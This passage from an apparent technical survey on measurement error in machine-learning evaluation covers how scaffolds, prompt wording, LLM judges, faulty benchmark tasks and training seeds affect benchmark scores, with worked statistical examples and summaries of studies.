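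### Scaffolds

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold (or harness), the software that writes its prompts, gives it tools, manages its history and decides when to stop. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. The test should measure this effect for a customer who buys a model and scaffold together, but the effect is an error when someone uses the score to rank the models themselves.

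*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each combination, for 8,025 attempts in total. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12 percent, the interaction between model and scaffold for 12 percent, and reruns for 18 percent. These are shares of raw sums of squares, so the first three shares also include some rerun noise. In a design of this size, noise alone would produce about 6 of the interaction's 12 percentage points.

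The scaffolds differed mainly in how often the agent gave an answer. The researchers compared answer rates on two kinds of task and found differences of up to 54 points between scaffolds. On the questions that every scaffold answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed existing results from 22 agent benchmarks. For nine of them, with 54 models and about 30,000 attempts, they calculated reliability coefficients for two different claims. When the claim was about fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. When it was about the models alone, reliability was between 0.15 and 0.84. However many tasks a benchmark has, reliability for ranking models cannot exceed

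M/(M + H/n)

where M is the variance between models, H is the variance of the interaction between models and scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. The number of tasks does not appear in this formula. Unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10, and on the web-browsing test Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

These estimates are imprecise because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues put the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the models at 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gives an estimate that is also imprecise, with a reliability of 0.25 for ranking a handful of models across four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks, and an interval from 0 to 0.88.

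*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models in six scaffolds. The interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The difference between two models tested in the same scaffold therefore has a standard deviation of 4.9 points (3.5 × √2) from this source alone, so the choice of scaffold could explain a lead of almost 10 points. The leaderboard's own intervals, which account only for variation between reruns, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while Messing's separated none.

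In a small experiment, random variation in a model's answers can look like an effect of the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o solved 67 percent in one scaffold and 40 percent in another, a gap of four tasks. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an identical set-up at temperature 0, its score rose from 73 to 87 percent, a gain of two tasks.

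### Prompt wording

Even a multiple-choice test needs a template that tells the model how to answer. Epoch AI found that four programs for running the science test GPQA-Diamond each used a different template, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. Scores for the open model gpt-oss ranged from 74 to 80 percent across prompts and temperatures. On a test of only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the set-up stayed the same.

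Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found larger effects by altering the questions. They added typos, stray quotation marks or personas, or paraphrased the text, without changing the correct answer. They then split the variance of each model's scores into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for about half of the total variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. Because each model answered each version only once, the effect of wording can't be separated from random variation in the answers, and *Brittlebench* calls its figures an upper bound.

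*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates the effects of rewording and resampling by comparing repeated answers to one wording with answers to several equivalent wordings. Rewording changed whether the answer was correct more often than resampling did. Using five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the score for solving a question at least once by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the score for solving it every time by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

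Rewording a prompt can change the marks on many questions without changing the total score much, because answers that become wrong can be offset by others that become right. Messing tested three models on 200 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, using four wordings and three temperatures, with eight repeats. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent between wordings. Prompt effects made up 2.7 percent of the variance of the average score, while differences between questions made up about 80 percent.

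Messing also tried a fifth wording, which did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of their responses. Counting these as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of variance from 2.7 to 70 percent. Such a share therefore depends heavily on which wordings the researcher considers equivalent.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to list uses for a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and collected 100 answers per prompt from each model.

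| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated answers | 11% | 34% |

Five of the ten prompts used a strategy to improve answers, such as asking the model to adopt a creative persona. The 36 percent for originality therefore shows how far a prompt can steer a model, but it is little help in estimating the effect of accidental differences between laboratories' templates.

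### Automated graders

When no program can check an answer, evaluators often have another language model, called a judge, mark it. Messing examined this step using the safety benchmark AILuminate and 141 responses from four models. Three judges marked every response, with five wordings of the instructions and eight repeats. Differences between the judges' average marks accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the overall score. Another 16.7 percent came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4 percent from judges reacting differently to the wording. The wording alone contributed less than 0.5 percent. Three judges are a small sample, but the judges' combined share of the variance stayed between 68 and 83 percent whichever judge Messing left out.

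The judge matters much less on some tasks than on others. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge explained 44 percent of the variance in scores for summaries but less than 1 percent for translations. Across all tasks it explained 8.7 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for the method of prompting the judge and 5.6 percent for the interaction between the two.

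Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two equivalent instructions. It compared each judge's agreement with itself across the two wordings to its agreement when the wording stayed the same. Rewording lowered agreement on all four kinds of task, and on two of them the drop exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful effect.

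Collecting more data with a single judge can make a confidence interval less trustworthy. Messing showed this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The goal was to estimate the average result over three judges and five wordings. The 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the overall average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's average.

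### Broken test questions

Varying the machines, prompts and graders does not expose a fault in the test itself. ISO calls such a fault a bias of the measurement method, and gives the example of a chemical method that consistently fails to extract all the sulphur from a compound. Laboratories that follow the method agree with one another, but they all report too little sulphur.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent.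 Neither review examined the unflagged tasks in the same depth, so the estimate excludes faults that the filter missed.

In some broken tasks, the tests require details that the instructions omit or contradict, so correct work fails. In others, the tests check too little, so incomplete work passes. These faults can therefore lower or raise a score. The best models now pass 80.3 percent of the tasks. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score must come from broken tasks.

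For a score of 80 percent on 731 tasks, the usual 95% interval is about plus or minus 3 points. This interval does not account for faulty tasks, because its formula uses only the score and the number of tasks. Rerunning the benchmark, even in other laboratories, would reproduce the same faults. OpenAI found them by having people and AI agents read the tasks, and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

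### Disclosure, deliberate variation and a second laboratory

Describing the set-up is the easiest reporting requirement for an evaluator to meet. The international vocabulary of metrology from JCGM, a joint committee of measurement organizations, advises stating, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not. For an agent benchmark, these conditions include the prompt, sampling settings, scaffold, resource and time limits, the company that hosts the model, and any judge. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show which old results are still comparable. If the first number changes, evaluators must rerun the test. If the second changes, they need only regrade saved attempts, and if the third changes, they can reuse the old results.

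Evaluators can unknowingly report settings that were never applied. Epoch AI found that when evaluators chose a model's reasoning level through an intermediary, the setting did not reach one hosting company, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high.

Evaluators can also vary the set-up on purpose. In Messing's projections for AILuminate, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Running all the judges, wordings and repeats would have cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5 percent. Wang counts prompt formatting as a further source of noise, which evaluators could vary from question to question. If they assign one of several templates to each question at random, the score no longer depends on a single template, and the test needs no extra answers.

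A second laboratory that repeats a test from the published description, using its own machines and software, also changes factors that nobody thought to vary deliberately. The repeat is less informative if both laboratories use the same scaffold and hosting company. Two laboratories are too few to measure how much set-ups vary, and ISO warns that with fewer than 30 participants, the actual coverage of its limits for differences between laboratories can be far from the stated 95 percent. But two are enough to reveal a discrepancy, such as the mismatch between Anthropic's scores and the official leaderboard.

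## Variance between training runs on standard benchmarks

The experiments in the last three sections tested finished models. Training a recipe again from a new seed adds another source of variation, the seed effect, whose variance is A in the repeated-measures model. The invented example in the section on variance components set A at 0.0001, a standard deviation of one point between runs. If real values of A are close to zero, a laboratory can compare two recipes by training each once, but if they are larger, one recipe may score higher only because of its seed.

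### Two recipes tested on the same questions

Suppose the laboratory in that example develops a second recipe and trains one model with each, and both models answer the same 500 questions four times. Both recipes have the variance components used earlier, with 0.05 for the interaction between seeds and questions (C) and 0.08 for answer noise (E). If each question is equally hard for both recipes, question difficulty cancels in the paired difference. The seed effects remain because each recipe had its own training run.

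| Claim about the difference | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Between these two models, on these questions | 2E/(NK) = 0.00008 | 0.89 points |
| Between these two models, on new questions | 2(C/N + E/(NK)) = 0.00028 | 1.67 points |
| Between the two procedures, from one run each | 2(A + C/N + E/(NK)) = 0.00048 | 2.19 points |
| Between the two procedures, from five runs each | 0.00048/5 = 0.000096 | 0.98 points |

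Suppose the second model leads by 4 points. The 95% interval for the difference between the two trained models runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points, so the laboratory can conclude that the second model is better at questions of this kind. The interval for the difference between the two training procedures runs from -0.3 to 8.3 points, so the second procedure may be no better than the first. An analyst with only these two models' scores could calculate the standard error for the models (1.67) but not the one for the procedures (2.19).

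In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a team fine-tuned a model on training sets of several sizes, always with the same seed, and tested it on 1,000 items. The error rate seemed to fall steadily as the training set grew, from 4.9 to 3.5 percent. Going from 2,000 to 2,348 examples lowered it by 1.0 point, and the interval calculated from the test items, 0.1 to 2.0 points, excluded zero. The team then repeated the training with three other seeds, and the average error rate stayed between 3.97 and 4.07 percent for all training set sizes.

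### Early measurements on small tasks

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several sources of variation separately. For each source, they trained 200 times with different seeds and kept everything else fixed. The five tasks were recognizing objects in small photographs (the benchmark CIFAR-10), outlining objects in images, judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system. Their models were small by current standards, so the amounts of variation they found are mostly of historical interest.

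The choice of data produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, and changing the order of the training examples had about the same effect as changing the weights. The variances from the individual sources did not add up to the total because the sources are not independent.

Bouthillier and colleagues redrew the training set with replacement for each run and tested the model on the examples left out of the draw, so both the training data and the test questions changed. The spread in scores roughly matched the usual standard error of a test score, √(p(1 − p)/n). Much of the variance they attributed to data sampling therefore seems to come from the choice of test questions.

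They also repeated the search for good hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They ran 20 independent searches with each of three common methods, trying up to 200 settings per search. On average, the choice of settings caused as much variance as the initial weights. A claim about a training procedure that includes tuning ought to include this variance, but repeating the search for every run takes a lot of computing time. A hundred complete repetitions took 1,070 hours.

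A cheaper method is to tune once and then train 100 times, varying everything except the hyperparameters. This took 21 hours, a 51-fold saving, but the runs share one set of tuned hyperparameters and are therefore correlated. If each run has variance V and any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the average of k runs has variance

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

which cannot fall below ρV however many runs the laboratory adds. Varying more sources makes the runs less alike and so lowers ρ. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, which was the usual practice, 100 runs were at best about as precise as two complete repetitions. When they varied everything except the hyperparameters, 100 runs were worth between 2 and 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task. The cheaper method is clearly better than the usual practice, but on some tasks it gives up most of the precision of the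 expensive one.

### Ten language models with 7 billion weights

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, each with 7 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens. The runs had different initial weights but used the same data in the same order. They saved 21 checkpoints from each run and tested them on 13 benchmarks, one of them in two formats.

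Their main table lists the standard deviation between seeds beside the 95% confidence interval for a single model, and they conclude that the standard deviation is generally well below the interval. However, the table gives the interval as a half-width, which is 1.96 standard errors, while the seed column gives one standard deviation. Dividing the half-widths by 1.96 puts both on the same scale. Both spread columns below are averages over all the checkpoints, in percentage points.

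| Benchmark | Final score | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 29.1% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MATH | 1.5% | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Natural Questions | 16.4% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| TriviaQA | 42.7% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| MMLU, second format | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
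| HumanEval | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |

On the first five benchmarks in the table, the spread between seeds is larger than the error from the choice of questions. With ten runs, a standard deviation can easily be off by 30 percent, so chance may explain the small differences on the trivia tests Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

The MMLU and MATH results are also weak evidence about ability. MMLU questions have four options, and the models scored 25.9 percent, which is about what guessing would give. A model that guesses can gain or lose a little by favouring one letter, so scores can differ between runs even if no model can answer the questions. In the second format, where models choose between the answer texts instead of the letters, scores rose to 37.5 percent and the spread between seeds fell to 0.22 points, about half the question error. The models solved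 almost none of the MATH problems. BIG-Bench Hard is therefore the best evidence in this table that some runs produced better models than others.

Madaan and colleagues recommend replacing right-or-wrong marks with continuous scores, such as the probability a model assigns to an answer, because these have a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation. That ratio is not a good guide to usefulness, since it was 348 for the continuous score on MMLU even though the models were guessing. Continuous scores also rose more steadily during training on most benchmarks, which is better support for the recommendation.

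### Initial weights, data order and failed runs

Because all ten of these models saw the data in the same order, the experiment may underestimate the spread between ordinary training runs. A comparison on a smaller model suggests any underestimate is small. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes three sets of five runs of a model with 300 million weights. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources were independent and additive, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs per set are too few to rank the sources, but they suggest that changing either one alone produces most of the variation seen when both change.

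Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found the same pattern in benchmark scores. Across eight training runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens, scores on some benchmarks varied by 2 to 4 points. Scores still varied substantially when the runs used the same data order and differed only in their initial weights. Scores on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage, were relatively stable, as Madaan and colleagues also found. Allen-Zhu concludes that the gains of about 2 points in many published comparisons of architectures at this scale are indistinguishable from noise.

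The largest public collection of repeated language-model runs covers smaller models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds at each size, except in two runs of the largest model, which were also the only runs in which the loss suddenly spiked during training.

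Models with similar scores still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. On a test with four equally popular options, two models trained from different seeds would then choose the same answer on about 62 percent of the questions. Their differences must have largely cancelled out in the total score.

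### Lucky seeds and new test data

Scores can differ slightly between training runs even if every run produces an equally good model, because each run happens to get a different set of test examples right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argued that this explains almost all of the variation between runs of standard image classifiers.

Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 passes through the training data, with 60,000 runs at each length. After 64 passes, the average accuracy was 94.42 percent and the standard deviation between runs was 0.149 points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Someone who tried enough seeds could have found a network that scored above 95 percent, with over a tenth fewer errors than the average run.

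To test whether this luck carried over to new data, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second. Choosing a seed by its test score therefore barely improved performance on unseen images.

Jordan then tested whether the errors on different images were independent. For one image, 36.2 percent of the networks gave the right answer, and for another, 60.7 percent did. If the errors are independent, both answers should be right in 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97 percent, of runs. The actual figure was 21.83 percent. If errors are independent on all n images, and image i has an error rate of εᵢ across runs, the variance of the test score between runs is

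(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the 64-pass networks this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, against the 0.149 that Jordan measured.

This question-by-question calculation misses the seed effect, so Jordan used the shortfall to estimate A. Subtracting the predicted variance from the real variance and multiplying by n/(n − 1) gives an unbiased estimate. The resulting standard deviation was 0.033 points in true accuracy, the accuracy a network would have on an unlimited supply of similar images. The variance in true accuracy was about one twentieth of the variance in test scores. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation in true accuracy was almost the same, at 0.034 points.

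Jordan also explained why test scores vary between runs. Taken together, the networks from many runs are approximately calibrated. Of the images that 30 to 40 percent of the networks label as cats, for example, about 30 to 40 percent are cats. The networks must therefore disagree on uncertain images. For a task with two classes, Jordan proved that calibration implies a variance between runs of about (error rate)/(2n), where n is the number of test images, when true accuracy hardly varies. With an error rate of 10 percent on 500 test images, the standard deviation is 1 point even if all the runs are equally good. The formula closely matched the spread on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made by regrouping the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

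If language models behaved like these classifiers, comparing recipes would take much less compute. In the two-recipe example, an A as small as Jordan's would reduce the standard error for the two procedures from 2.19 points to 1.67, the same as for the two trained models. The interaction between seeds and questions would remain, but it already shows up as variation from question to question, so a paired error bar calculated from one run of each recipe would cover the variation between seeds too.

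Jordan found clear exceptions, however:

- **Short training.** After 4 passes, the standard deviation between runs was 0.56 points, while independent errors predicted 0.22. True accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.52 points.
- **Unstable fine-tuning.** Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a test of whether two sentences mean the same. True accuracy varied by 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one, whose test scores could differ by more than 15 points.
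- **Test data unlike the training data.** The ImageNet networks differed much more on sketches of the same objects, with a standard deviation of 0.257 points in true accuracy.

Setting the learning rate too high also increased the differences between runs. Doubling the rate from its best value raised the standard deviation of test scores only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but it raised the estimated variance in true accuracy fivefold.

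### Evidence of real differences between runs

Jordan's formula is a simple check on other studies. If errors are independent, the variance between runs with average accuracy p on n questions cannot exceed p(1 − p)/n, the variance from the choice of questions. It reaches this limit only when every question is equally hard. A larger variance shows that the seed raises or lowers scores on many questions together.

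The BIG-Bench Hard scores fail this check because the spread between seeds was 0.87 points and the limit is 0.55. Shared effects must therefore have had a standard deviation of at least 0.7 points. These effects may not extend to every question, since the benchmark consists of separate tasks and a seed could affect some more than others. The HellaSwag results are compatible with independent errors, since the spread was less than half the limit.

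Some image classifiers also vary more between runs than independent errors would allow. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained three kinds of network on three datasets, with 50 runs of each combination. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points. The highest came from ConvNeXt-Tiny on a dataset with 10,000 test images, where independent errors could produce at most 0.5 points at any accuracy. Fifty runs are enough to rule out chance as the cause of the excess. Huang had deliberately left out two techniques that steady this network's training, so the excess may be a case of the instability that Jordan described.

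The seed effect can easily be the larger source of uncertainty in language model loss, because validation sets are so big. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports five runs of a model with 50 million weights, evaluated on 204,800 text samples. The researchers subtracted the estimated sampling noise from the variance between runs and found that seed effects dominated the remaining uncertainty. This is compatible with Jordan's results, since a larger test set shrinks every component except A.

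Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several large models to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training sets and recipes, they retrained one configuration, based on a Qwen model with about 36 billion weights, with different seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 items. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

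Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the training variation at roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points. They seem to be comparing the range of three runs with a 95% margin of error. If so, the standard error from sampling is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs, 4.4 points, is about two and a half times as large. But three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, and their 95% interval for it is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even this interval assumes that scores are normally distributed, whereas two of the runs scored almost the same and the third scored far lower.

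The low run's score on logic questions fell from about 55 to 35.6, which accounts for most of the drop in the overall average. It omitted the answer line that the prompt requested in 41 percent of cases, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the other two runs. Many of its errors therefore had the same cause and were not independent. The result resembles Jordan's unstable fine-tuning of BERT more than it contradicts the findings for fully trained classifiers. The next section covers outcomes that fall into two clusters like this.

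More training data can shrink the differences between seeds. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports results for a text classifier fine-tuned on different amounts of data and tested on 1,065 items. With a fifth of the data, two seeds gave a standard deviation of 1.59 points, above the question error of 1.23. With half the data, the standard deviation was 0.73, below the question error of 1.10. With all the data, four seeds scored between 86.8 and 86.9 percent. Two seeds are very few, but the trend agrees with Jordan's comparison of short and long training.

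The value of A therefore depends on how the model is trained and tested. It can be negligible when training is long and stable and the test resembles the training data, but it can be several points when fine-tuning is unstable. A researcher who has trained only once may not know which case applies. A loss spike is a useful warning, as in the PolyPythias runs, but another seed could give a different score even when the loss curve is smooth.

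### How many runs a comparison needs

The formula for the number of coding agent runs also works for training runs, with σ as the standard deviation of scores across separately trained models. In the invented example σ is 1.55 points, so detecting a 2-point difference between recipes with 80 percent power takes 10 training runs of each. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who aimed for 90 percent power, calculated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points, both more than they had the resources for.

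Bouthillier and colleagues proposed comparing two methods by P(A > B), the share of paired runs in which method A scores higher than method B. They call A better if the 95% interval for this share lies entirely above 0.5 and extends past 0.75. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a share of 0.75 means their average scores differ by about 0.95 standard deviations, or 1.5 points in the invented example.

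In simulations, they compared this rule with two common practices. The first compares one run of each method, and the second compares averages over 50 runs. Both accept A only if its lead is at least as large as a typical published improvement.

| Rule | False alarms | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Averages of 50 runs, fixed threshold | below 5% | about 90% |
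| P(A > B), 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging did badly because its threshold was fixed at about two standard deviations of a single run, regardless of how many runs were averaged. An ordinary t-test avoids this problem because it sets its threshold from the observed variance and the number of runs. The proposed rule also has weaknesses. It measures a gain relative to the noise, so a gain of 0.15 points would count as meaningful for a network as stable as Jordan's. It also needs a fair number of runs. If A wins all three pairs, bootstrapping those pairs gives an interval from 1 to 1 for A's win rate, although fair coin flips would produce the same result one time in eight.

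Knopov and Shvai (2026) point out in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that a non-significant difference between two or three runs does not show that two methods perform equally well. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The methods count as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies inside that margin.

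Knopov had earlier compared two ways of training a network to detect unfamiliar images, with two runs of each. The methods differed by less than 0.006 in AUC, here the chance that the network ranks an unfamiliar image above a familiar one. This difference was within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the test did not establish that the methods were equivalent. The later analysis showed that the experiment had only about a 3 percent chance of establishing equivalence. With two runs per method, the confidence interval extends at least 2.9 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it almost never fits inside the margin. Even if the methods were exactly equal, reaching 80 percent power would take 12 runs of each.

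Researchers sometimes use the same seeds for both recipes so that they need fewer runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) uses an economic simulation to show that this makes a comparison more precise when results from the same seed tend to rise and fall together, but doesn't help when those results are unrelated. In neural-network training, researchers often have little reason to expect such a link. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that the smallest possible change to one starting weight can cause as much variation as a new seed, and a new recipe changes much more than that.

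Some results hint that two versions of a model trained with the same seed have correlated scores. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 percent across three seeds, while the gain from an extra training stage was steadier, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Three seeds are too few to establish a correlation, and on a grammar test the effect of the same stage ranged from -0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed. There is a stronger reason to expect a correlation in the paired design of the Multi-Bootstrap, because both versions start from the same pre-trained model.

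More runs also cannot show whether a result holds beyond the test. The two-recipe example assumed that each question is equally hard for both recipes, but a new recipe may help with geometry and do nothing for probability. Its average gain then depends on how many geometry questions the test contains. Knopov and Shvai show that this effect does not shrink with more runs or appear in the spread between them. An analyst can estimate it by resampling the questions, provided they are a fair sample of those that matter. To learn whether the gain extends to a different kind of test, the analyst needs more than one benchmark.

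## Abilities and behaviours that differ between training seeds

A training run can miss a skill and still produce a model with a normal score. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 500 questions require converting units. Models that have learned to do this get nine of the ten right, and the others get one. Learning the skill adds eight right answers, or 1.6 points. In the invented example from the earlier sections, scores from different runs have a standard deviation of 1.55 points, so nobody could tell from the scores which runs had learned to convert units. But a user who needs conversions would get correct answers 90 percent of the time from one model and 10 percent from another.

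The repeated-measures model includes such differences in the interaction between seeds and questions. It treats this interaction as independent across questions, which is wrong here because each training run gets the ten conversion questions either all right or all wrong.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to the next token. These predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than for rare tokens and content words. After a period of divergence, larger models became more alike again late in training, while the smallest never did. Ordinary text consists mostly of common words, so an average over it can look stable even if the models' predictions differ on rare ones.

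### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat these models as equivalent, but when the training data does not determine how a model should behave on other kinds of input, its behaviour can depend on the seed.

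The BERT models that Sellam and colleagues trained from 25 seeds illustrate how abilities can differ between training seeds. The researchers fine-tuned each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can learn to do this by using grammar, but it can also get many ordinary examples right by checking whether the two sentences share most of their words. The challenge set HANS includes pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer".

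Two systems built on the same pre-trained model gave the same answer on 93.6 percent of ordinary examples, compared with 90.1 percent for two built on different pre-trained models. On the HANS pairs that defeat the shortcut, agreement was 88.3 percent with the same pre-trained model and 81.9 percent with different ones. Accuracy on those pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pre-training seeds.

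### Addition with hundreds of seeds

If a model either learns a skill or doesn't, scores for that skill across seeds should form two clusters instead of a bell curve. Seeing the clusters takes many more runs than researchers usually have. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) got enough runs by training very small models from hundreds of seeds. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers.

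At many model sizes, some runs did well on sums longer than those in training, others failed, and few fell in between. Single-layer models always failed, whatever their width, even though they added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly. At three layers, a separate cluster of successful runs appeared. As the models grew further, the share of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from low to high.

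Differences between seeds matter to a dispute about emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as models get larger, because researchers usually train only one model at each size. Using the same data and settings, Zhao and colleagues obtained a performance curve that stayed flat and then rose sharply with one seed, and a curve that climbed steadily with another. A sudden jump between two sizes may therefore mean only that the smaller model's run failed and the larger one's succeeded. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, while the average of the successful runs kept rising.

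Zhao and colleagues found that the runs still formed two clusters on a continuous measure, the loss on whichever token of the answer the model predicted worst. They were testing sceptics' argument that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Such scoring counts an answer with 39 of 40 digits right as wrong, so it can hide steady progress until every digit is right.

### Eighty versions of one language model

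Hundreds of full training runs are impractical for larger models, so Zhao and colleagues imitated them. They reset the weights in the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, to random values. They then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, using new random weights each time.

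With 5 percent MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10 percent, one cluster of models stayed near zero and another scored 25 percent or more. With more than 20 percent, all 80 models scored about as well as guessing or better. For the 10 percent mixture, the researchers also examined the loss and applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. The test rejected a single peak with p < 0.001.

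Guessing gives 25 percent, so the clusters differ mainly in whether the models had learned to answer with a letter, rather than in their knowledge. This is also true of the continuous measure, because a model that hasn't learned the format also assigns a low probability to the right letter. Still, the result shows that chance in training can determine whether a model acquires a particular habit.

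Replacing a model's top layers gives weaker evidence about differences between seeds than retraining the whole model. All 80 models kept the lower layers from one pre-training run. A new seed would have changed those layers too, so the experiment may understate how much full runs differ. It may also exaggerate the difference, because the researchers damaged a working model and gave it too little data to recover fully. They also chose conditions under which the skill is barely learnable. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how often ordinary pre-training fails to produce a skill.

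A difference in training length also weakens the comparison between sizes. With 10 percent MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B did about as well as guessing or better in every run, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its size. But it also went through the training data five times, while the smaller model went through it twice.

### Skills that appear at random times

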